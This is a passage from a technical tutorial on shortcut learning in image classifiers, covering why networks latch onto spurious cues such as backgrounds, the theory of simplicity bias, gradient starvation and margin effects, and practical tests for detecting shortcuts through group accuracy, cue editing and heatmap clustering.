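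Other results do not fit the Whac-A-Mole pattern. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers, added background cues, watermark cues or both to the training pictures. Performance with both cues was between the results for each one alone, so the watermark seems to have drawn the network away from the more harmful background. Stojnić and colleagues found that making a network less sensitive to compression also made it less sensitive to resizing and to the camera, which they present as contradicting Li and colleagues. The two findings may concern different kinds of cue. Compression, resizing and camera type all leave traces in the same fine pixel detail, so a repair that suppresses this detail weakens all of them, whereas a background and a fire hydrant have no such traces in common.

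### Questions to put to a new dataset

Most of these cues are easier to find in a dataset's history than in a trained network's behaviour. Anyone who takes over a labelled image dataset can ask the following questions before training a network.

- **Who collected each class?** If one hospital, website or search term supplied most of a class, then every habit of that supplier is a possible cue. The sources of the negative examples matter as much as those of the positive ones.
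- **Where and when did they collect it?** Scenery, lighting and season all vary with place and date. A table of classes against locations will show whether some classes come from only a few places.
- **With what device, and what happened to the files afterwards?** Camera model, image size, file format and compression are often stored in the file, and a short script can compare them between classes. Re-saving all the files in one format does not erase the traces of earlier processing.
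- **What else appears in the frame?** It helps to look at a hundred pictures of one class side by side while ignoring the object. Writing, rulers, pen marks, borders, hands and other objects stand out quickly in this way.
- **Where is the object, and how large is it?** A class that is always central, or always fills the frame, offers its position or size as a cue.
- **Which properties of the object itself should count?** Somebody who knows the subject has to decide whether colour or texture is part of the definition, because no measurement on the images can settle that.

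A list of cues is most useful when it includes how accurately each cue predicts the label on its own. Suppose a skin-lesion dataset has 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign pictures, and clinic A supplied 900 of the malignant ones and 300 of the benign ones. A rule that calls every picture from clinic A malignant and every other picture benign gets 900 + 700 of the 2,000 right, which is 80%. A network that scores 82% on a random test set from this dataset may therefore have learned very little about lesions. To find out, its developers need a test set in which the clinic does not predict the diagnosis.

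## Predicting which cue the network will learn

Sometimes a cue's accuracy is enough to predict that a network will use it. Coloured MNIST, a benchmark from Arjovsky and colleagues, puts the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and colour agrees with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues trained an ordinary network on these data, and it scored 23.7% on the test images. It had relied mostly on colour, the more accurate cue in training.

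Waterbirds is harder to explain. The bird determines the label in every picture, while the background agrees with it in only 95%. A network that used only the bird could in principle reach a loss of zero, so minimising the ERM objective doesn't require using the background. Networks use it anyway, and the reason must lie in how training searches for a solution. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at a time. Features that the network learns early affect what it learns later.

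### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules first. Researchers originally saw it as a benefit that explained why large networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also make a network ignore features that are at least as predictive as the simple ones it learns.

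A feature's simplicity can be measured in artificial data where every feature is a single number, by counting the cuts needed to separate the classes. The more cuts a feature needs, the more complex it is. A linear feature needs one cut, because all examples of one class lie between 0.1 and 1 and all examples of the other between −1 and −0.1. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate in five separate bands.

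Each example in one experiment had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of a feature between test examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks ranked examples no better than chance. When they shuffled the other 49, the ranking stayed perfect and the scores hardly changed. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The networks were capable of learning the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the linear feature was removed. Combining several networks did not help, because each relied on the same feature.

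Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping the photographs between examples did not affect their accuracy. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

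In these experiments the simple feature was always right, so networks that relied on it lost nothing on an i.i.d. test. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature noisy, so that it could be right only 95% of the time, and paired it with 7-slab features that were always right. Small fully connected networks still used only the linear feature and scored 94–95% on test data, even after a search for the best learning rate, batch size and other settings. They reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than the linear feature can provide, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the examples that feature got wrong instead of learning a slab.

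A theorem in the same work covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a 3-slab feature. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, but its weights for the slab feature have hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for every example whose margin is large enough, so it does not directly cover cross-entropy.

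Nobody knows how to count the cuts a feature requires in real photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that studies of simplicity bias use partly artificial images because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the spurious features in ordinary datasets are the simple ones, but they have not measured this. The hypothesis is plausible when the competing cues are colour and shape. For example, a classifier can separate swans from most bears with a simple rule based on whiteness, though it will misclassify polar bears.

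### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than a simple boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The paper defines a shortcut feature as the more available but less predictive of two features.

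To vary predictivity and availability independently, they generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time. They spread each number over 100 input values and multiplied it by an amplification factor. Raising this factor made a feature more available without changing its predictivity. A network trained on 3,200 examples then classified 900 test points that covered every combination of the two numbers.

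A good classifier should use both features here, so some reliance on the shortcut is not an error. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did. This "shortcut bias" is 0 for the best classifier and can be at most 1. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

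They then turned the hidden numbers into pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours depended on the two numbers. Each shape's size determined its availability. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. This could partly explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

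Experiments on Waterbirds support that explanation. Hermann and colleagues varied how well the background predicted the label, while keeping the bird's predictivity at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy on these birds rose again when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. These changes didn't alter how often the background agreed with the label, so predictivity can't explain the improvement.

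They also give a mathematical account for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation that treats the network as a linear function of its weights. Let a be a feature's amplification, and μ a number that rises with its predictivity (1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, and 1.04 for 85%). With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

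a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0

A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore overtakes a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as large. The formula gives only the direction of the effect. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so it may be tiny near that threshold, and the experiment on depth used an amplification of 64. In a linear network the difference is always zero, which agrees with the experiments.

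Availability is useful for prediction only if someone can measure it before training, rather than infer it from the cue the network ended up using. Amplification and size meet this condition because the researchers set them in advance. Earlier, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Developers who have labels for both features could make the same measurement on their own data.

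### Convolutional networks, perceptrons and transformers

Availability depends on the network as well as on the image. In the stars-and-moons example, a fully connected network learned a rule based on location that a convolutional network could not have learned. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the training images in four standard datasets of small images, and the patch's position indicated the class.

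All three designs were almost perfect on test pictures with the patch and much worse without it. The drop was largest for transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, and it grew with longer training and higher learning rates (larger training steps). In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added cues based on brightness. Convolutional networks at low learning rates were again the least susceptible to the shortcuts. Transformers without position embeddings made almost no use of the real content of the images.

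This is not good evidence that transformers are more prone to shortcuts in general. The original cue was a position, so the test favoured convolutional networks. The result without position embeddings probably comes from the brightness cue, since a network can detect brightness without information about how the pieces of an image are arranged, but needs that information to recognise a shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that, on ImageNet pictures with shuffled tiles, a vision transformer used shape at least as much as a ResNet-50 did. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether properties of the cue predict reliance on it within each family of models, rather than which design is best.

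The effect of the learning rate also varies between experiments. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA. Increasing both the learning rate and the penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy by 20 percentage points. This result may differ from the white-patch result because the patch matched the label in every training picture, whereas CelebA contains exceptions to its shortcut, such as blond men. These exceptions keep influencing the weights after the network has learned it.

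### How a learned shortcut weakens the remaining training signal

The size of that influence follows from the loss. Suppose there are two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network gives image x a score f(x) whose sign is its answer. The margin is m = y f(x), which is positive when the answer is right. The cross-entropy loss of one example, which for two classes is also called the logistic loss, is

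ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Its slope is

dℓ/dm = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −1 / (1 + e^m)

By the chain rule, a gradient-descent step moves the weights θ in the direction

−∂ℓ/∂θ = [1 / (1 + e^m)] × y ∂f/∂θ

The last part, y ∂f/∂θ, is the direction that would raise this example's margin fastest. The factor in front of it scales the example's contribution to the update, and equals 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is about 0, and falls to 0.05 at a margin of 2.94 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5. It approaches 1 for an example that the network gets badly wrong.

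A picture that the network already classifies with a large margin adds almost nothing to further learning, whichever feature produced the margin. If the background produced it, the picture does almost nothing to make the network learn the bird.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the cited papers. Take 10,000 examples, a shortcut that is right on 9,500 of them, and a classifier that uses only this shortcut. If the weight of the shortcut is w, the margin is w on the majority and −w on the minority. The weight stops changing when the two groups pull equally hard in opposite directions:

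9,500 / (1 + e^w) = 500 / (1 + e^(−w))

This gives e^w = 19, so w = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Each majority example now pulls with strength 0.05 and each minority example with strength 0.95. Each group's total pull is 475, and these totals cancel for the shortcut's weight.

Suppose the network could also use a core feature that is right on every example. All 10,000 examples pull towards it, so the two totals add up to 950. That is 19% of the pull towards the core feature at the start of training, when every margin was 0 and the pull was 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000. The 500 exceptions supply half of what remains, each pulling 19 times as hard as a majority example.

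For a shortcut that is right on a share q of the examples, the remaining fraction is 4q(1 − q).

| Shortcut is right on | Margin at which its weight settles | Remaining pull towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.4% |

When a shortcut is right on every example, the margin grows without limit and the remaining gradient towards learning the core feature tends to zero. This calculation assumes that the network learns the shortcut before it uses the core feature at all. Availability matters because it affects which of the two the network learns first. If the network learned the core feature first, the same effect would hold back the shortcut.

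*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that features which occur often in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined it formally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof covers two classes and two features, in the same kind of linear approximation that Hermann and colleagues used. Hermann and colleagues object that its notion of strength combines predictivity with availability, so it can't be used to determine which of the two is responsible.

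A small experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues shows how abrupt the effect can be. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, where the two classes formed interlocking crescents. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate almost exclusively, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, penalties on the weights and other common techniques did not restore the curved boundary.

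Although gradient starvation can be harmful, Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that it also protects networks from overfitting, because it stops them from learning weak features that may be accidents of the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a related trade-off exists in regression, where using a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

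### Learning the core feature or memorising the exceptions

A pull of 19% is weaker than before, but it can still move the weights over a long training run, and the result depends on where it moves them. The 500 exceptions can raise their margins through the core feature or through details of individual pictures, such as one particular branch behind one particular bird.

Without such details, the classifier learns to rely on the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a dataset with only four different points, representing cows and camels on grass and on sand. Each point has two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. A linear classifier trained on these data for long enough puts a negligible share of its weight on the background, however strongly the background correlates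 with the animal.

But "long enough" can be extremely long. In the example with a 95% shortcut, the equations show that the shortcut's weight settles near ½ ln 19, or 1.47, if both features have the same scale. The core weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time, because well-fitted examples contribute very small gradients. Reaching a core weight ten times the shortcut's takes about 1,600 times as much training as reaching one five times the shortcut's. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the general version, in which the relative weight of the spurious feature falls no faster than 1/ln t after training time t, and more slowly still when the correlation is stronger. They call the cause a statistical skew.

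An experiment tested this on neural networks using two training sets. In the first, a spurious cue agreed with the label half the time. The second had the same examples, but with ten copies of each one where the cue agreed with the label. Copying examples adds nothing new to memorise or separate, so any difference between the resulting networks must come from the changed balance of influence between examples where the cue agreed with the label and those where it didn't. Networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue at test time.

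In this two-number model the core weight is always the larger, so the model classifies the exceptions correctly unless the background cue becomes stronger at test time. Real networks misclassify many new exceptions even when they classify nearly all the training ones correctly, as with the 56 waterbirds on land. Memorisation better explains how these networks fit the training exceptions.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks with more than enough weights to fit the training data tend to learn solutions that require memorising few examples. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples with noisy core features and a nearly noise-free spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of cases. A rule based on the spurious feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The noise level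 they chose implies that the best rule based on the core features is wrong on about 16% of examples, so it would have to memorise about 480. Large models used the spurious feature and misclassified about 55% of new examples in the worst group. The best small model, which couldn't memorise, misclassified 28.5%.

When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models were no longer worse than small ones. This comparison covers only models trained with extra weight on the minority examples. With ordinary ERM, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

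That argument depends on noisy core features, but two further accounts explain why a network may memorise exceptions even when the core feature is always right. Both concern linear classifiers that can fit every training example. Gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights of such a classifier, since larger margins always lower the loss. The proportions between the weights gradually approach those of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

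Nagarajan and colleagues observe that a classifier needs a larger norm to separate more real images. If it uses the spurious feature for the majority of images, it needs the core features only for the minority where the spurious feature fails, which takes a smaller norm than separating all the images by their core features. Let r be the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all examples. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1.

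Reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by twice this weight. A typical margin of 1 therefore turns negative when the weight exceeds 0.5, which the lower bound guarantees once r is below 1/16. This does not happen in the four-point dataset because all its cows are identical, so separating many of them is no harder than separating one.

Puli and colleagues made the role of the individual details explicit, using examples that each consist of 300 numbers. One number is a core feature that always equals the label, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000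 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

A second illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, shows why the core feature loses. Take 10,000 examples with only 10 exceptions, a shortcut of size 10 and 3,000 noise values per example. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. Compare it with a classifier that ignores the core feature:

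- **Shortcut.** A weight of 0.2 adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the margin of every ordinary example and subtracts 2 from the margin of every exception. It adds 0.04 to the sum of squares.
- **Noise.** The classifier adds up the noise of the 10 exceptions, each multiplied by its label, and uses a scaled copy of the result as its noise weights. At the right scale, this raises the margin of each exception by about 4 and adds about 0.05 to the sum of squares. The noise of other examples is unrelated, so their margins typically change by only about 0.2.

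All training margins are now above 1, and the sum of squared weights is about 0.09 instead of 1. The max-margin classifier's sum can't be larger, so its core weight can't exceed about 0.3. A new exception doesn't share the memorised noise, so the second classifier gives it a margin of about −2 and confidently misclassifies it.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. Their classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure does not require an excess of weights. Small neural networks trained on the same kind of data also did worse than chance.

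They use this result to criticise the other explanations. Simplicity bias describes which features a network learns early, but does not explain why it fails to learn a better one later. It also can't explain why a network learns one feature over another when both are linear, as they are here. They show that their data violate an assumption in the theory of gradient starvation, although the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from that theory still works there. They attribute this to the penalty making the margins more equal. In their linear example, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin can only be using the core feature.

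These results seem to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models are not biased towards amplified features. The results probably differ because their inputs contained only the two features, spread over 100 values, with no separate noise that a linear classifier could use to memorise the exceptions. Amplification can therefore harm a linear model if each example also has its own details, as photographs always do. Linear classifiers are still only a rough guide to deep networks, which change their features during training instead of only weighting fixed ones.

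### A proof for a network that learns its own features

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network whose features change during training. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two values, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. This is a simple model of a core feature that depends on a combination of parts, because neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is a linear spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining values are random.

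The network has two layers with ReLU activations, and SGD on the logistic loss trains both layers together. Every batch consists of new examples. The network therefore never sees an example twice and has no opportunity to memorise exceptions, so any failure must have a different cause from the one in the max-margin accounts. Learning goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight for the spurious feature takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
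2. **Exponential growth.** The spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but start far behind, because a single value in the XOR pair has no correlation with the label that could give them an initial push. By the end of this phase the network's answer on almost every input is simply the third value.
3. **Suppression.** The majority examples now have large margins and exert little pull. Growth of the spurious weights slows down but continues, and the XOR weights stay close to their small starting values. This phase takes up most of the training.

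Under the theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as d grows. This happens even though the network can't memorise and has enough data to learn the core feature, XOR, if the spurious feature were absent. The sample size is roughly d multiplied by a power of log d.

The theorem requires a nearly perfect correlation: the minority share λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. A fixed minority of 5%, as in Waterbirds, does not meet this condition. Only the last phase needs the condition, and the fast initial growth of the spurious feature also occurs when λ stays constant.

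With a constant λ, the spurious weights stop growing when the average margin they produce reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is ln 19 for λ = 0.05, as in the earlier calculation. The minority examples then keep contributing a steady gradient. In simulations with 100 input values, when λ was large enough, this gradient led several hidden units to begin learning XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still used the spurious feature, with some hidden units specialising in that feature and others in XOR.

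LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this evidence as preliminary. They support it with an idealised calculation for a single hidden unit. Once the spurious weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the average remaining pull per example, which was 950/10,000 = 0.095 in the earlier calculation. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the formula predicts that it takes about 22 times as long to overtake the spurious weight when the minority is 0.1% of the data as when it is 5%. A developer who stops training before then gets a shortcut classifier, although the same network might have learned the core feature with more time.

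The separate groups of hidden units also matter for repairs, because retraining only the last layer can work if the core feature is already present in the layers below. A shortcut learned on earlier data can hold back learning on the next task in the same way, if it already lets the network fit most of the new examples.

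## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on a shortcut

How well a cue predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it suggest whether the network will learn it, but only tests on the trained network can confirm this. The easiest test compares accuracy between groups of images. Editing a suspected cue gives stronger evidence because the rest of the image stays the same. Both tests require a suspected cue, so a thorough check also includes a search for cues that nobody has listed, and sometimes an examination of the network's internal units.

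### Step 1: Measure accuracy in each group

To test for a shortcut, researchers record the cue for every test image and compute accuracy for each combination of label and cue. Suppose the cue appears with its usual label in 95% of the images, and a classifier is right on 98% of the images in each of these groups and 40% in each of the others. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. It would score 69% on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of image, and its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

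Worst-group accuracy is often the least certain figure. If the minority group has 50 test images and the network classifies 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Narrowing it to five points either way takes about 370 minority images. If the group makes up 5% of the data, a random test set would need some 7,400 images to contain that many. Collecting minority images deliberately takes fewer images overall, and the average can then be computed by weighting each group by its natural share. Taking the minimum of several noisy figures also tends to underestimate the worst group's accuracy. If four groups of 50 images all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 74%.

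Very small groups can also make a network look much more accurate than it is. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to find breast cancer in Camelyon17 images from two hospitals, where the hospital matched the label in 98% of cases. They trained for up to 300 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest accuracy on 200 validation images, a method that favours lucky results. Those images included only two from each minority group. The network scored 99% on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size. Even the mean of the four group accuracies was 75% in validation, because the network got both images right in one of the minority groups. On the test set, its accuracy on the worst group was 9.2%.

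Low worst-group accuracy can mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut or that one class is harder. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of minority images. They then tested the same birds on both backgrounds to separate the two explanations.

| Minority share in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
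|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

When half the training images show birds on the wrong background, the background carries no information about the bird. Accuracy on waterbirds is still about 15 points lower than on landbirds, probably because the training set has more than three times as many landbirds. The evidence for a shortcut is the difference in accuracy between backgrounds within a class. For waterbirds, this gap grows from almost nothing to 45 points when the share of wrong-background images falls to 5%. Even with no such images in training, the network recognised some birds on the wrong background, so it had not relied on the background alone.

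### Step 2: Change the suspected cue

A gap between groups can have causes other than the cue. For example, cows on sand may also stand further from the camera than cows on grass. Editing the cue within a picture avoids this problem. The edit can remove the cue, add it to pictures that lack it, or swap it for another class's version, as in the pictures of cats with elephant skin.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested for a shortcut by both removing and adding a source tag. The tag appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. They first tested a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns statistically. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and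 pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had little effect on a deep network trained for the same task, so only the Fisher vector classifier relied on this shortcut.

A single Ferrari is only an anecdote. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the addition test into a rate, which they call the spurious score. For a cue c that accompanies class j in training, it is

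score = P(answer is j after adding c | answer was not j before)

They treated a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and cue they tested. The score counts only changes towards class j, so it is less affected by mistakes caused by covering part of the image.

Adding a cue can also create a group of images that the dataset lacks. In a collection of skin photographs from the ISIC archive, coloured calibration patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. To measure accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, Le and colleagues inserted patches into the 821 malignant test pictures. ResNet-18 recognised 57% of these lesions as malignant without the patch and 37% with it. Repeating the test with a grey patch of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from covering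 the skin.

Removing part of an image cleanly is harder, because a convolutional network needs a complete image, so something has to fill the hole. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, even when they removed the least relevant squares first. Once half of the squares were black, its predictions clustered in classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of the mask. A researcher who measured only the effect of removal would conclude that every part of the picture was important.

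With a vision transformer, a researcher can leave patches out of the input instead of replacing them with filler. In the same study, most of the transformer's predictions did not change even when large parts of the picture were missing. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares blacked out also reduced the problem, but this produces a different network from the one being tested.

The colour and outline of a mask can be cues. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), black masks often led the network to confuse the prairie grouse with the black grouse. For classes such as sunglasses, the outline of the mask apparently revealed the hidden object. The paper proposes also masking the network's intermediate outputs, so that the mask has less influence on the prediction.

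Control images help separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the edit. The simplest control covers an equally large region that should not matter. If covering a hospital tag changes 12% of the answers and covering the opposite corner changes 9%, only the three-point difference is evidence about the tag. For a swap, the control is a replacement that agrees with the label, as when Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds of the same class. Testing several fillers helps show whether a particular filler causes the loss in accuracy. Bersch and colleagues placed cut-out objects on black, white and noisy backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original pictures and varied little with the filler, so no single colour was responsible for the loss.

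Another option is to disturb a region without erasing it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, added random noise z to an image x, scaled by a mask m with values between 0 and 1:

x′ = x + σ (z ⊙ m)

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength. At σ = 0.25 people can still recognise everything in the picture, so a large fall in accuracy means the network depended on fine detail in that region. A small fall is weaker evidence that the network does not rely on the cue, since the cue is still there.

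### Step 3: Search for cues nobody has listed

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to examine the network's mistakes. With the accuracies from Step 1, a test set of 10,000 images produces 190 mistakes on the majority and 300 on the minority. Cows on sand and camels on grass make up 5% of the images but 61% of the mistakes, so anyone who compares the mistakes side by side will probably notice them. Singla and Feizi describe an earlier method, Barlow, that automates this by fitting decision trees to find features that many mistakes share. They also point out that Barlow finds nothing when the cue leads to correct answers. For example, a test set with no cows on sand has no such mistakes to group.

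Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps instead of mistakes, which also works for correct answers. They produced the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. A unit i receives a share of the relevance R of each unit j in the next layer, in proportion to its contribution z to that unit:

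Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Every pixel ends up with a relevance value, and the values add up to the original score. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) then shrinks the heatmaps of these values to a common size, links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and looks for well-separated clusters in the resulting graph. A person inspects the clusters and decides whether each reflects a valid way to recognise the class.

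For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse images, SpRAy produced four clusters. One centred on horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. SpRAy also revealed that the deep network had learned to use border padding to recognise aeroplanes. The developers had added the padding to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method with a score for how cleanly a class's heatmaps separate, so that people can inspect the most suspicious classes first.

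Delzer and Bender had much less success with SpRAy under harder conditions. All but one of their datasets had 1,000 training and validation images, with only ten in each minority group. The clusters matched the groups almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images they assigned to one minority group belonged there. They obtained no usable clusters when the cue was a person's gender. Some clusters followed unplanned cues, including a black bar on some images from one hospital. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the result.

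### Inspecting the features behind each class

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a network's last hidden layer, because the score for each class is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, that is, to withstand small image changes designed to fool it, because people find the units of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five units that contributed most to the class's score on average. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps, and judged whether the unit responded to the object itself, another object or the background.

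The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these affected 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The share of affected classes may be different for ImageNet as a whole, since Singla and Feizi had picked classes on which several models did especially well or badly. They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the highlighted regions. Without noise, its accuracy on "drake", a male duck, was 95.4%. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6.

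Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, argue that the units with the highest average contribution often respond to similar pictures and miss smaller subgroups. They therefore used principal component analysis to find combinations of units whose contributions vary most within a class. For "hummingbird", one combination responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the training pictures. They also altered a plain grey image to strengthen each combination's response. If a feeder appeared without a bird and the network still predicted "hummingbird", the feeder alone was probably enough for that prediction.

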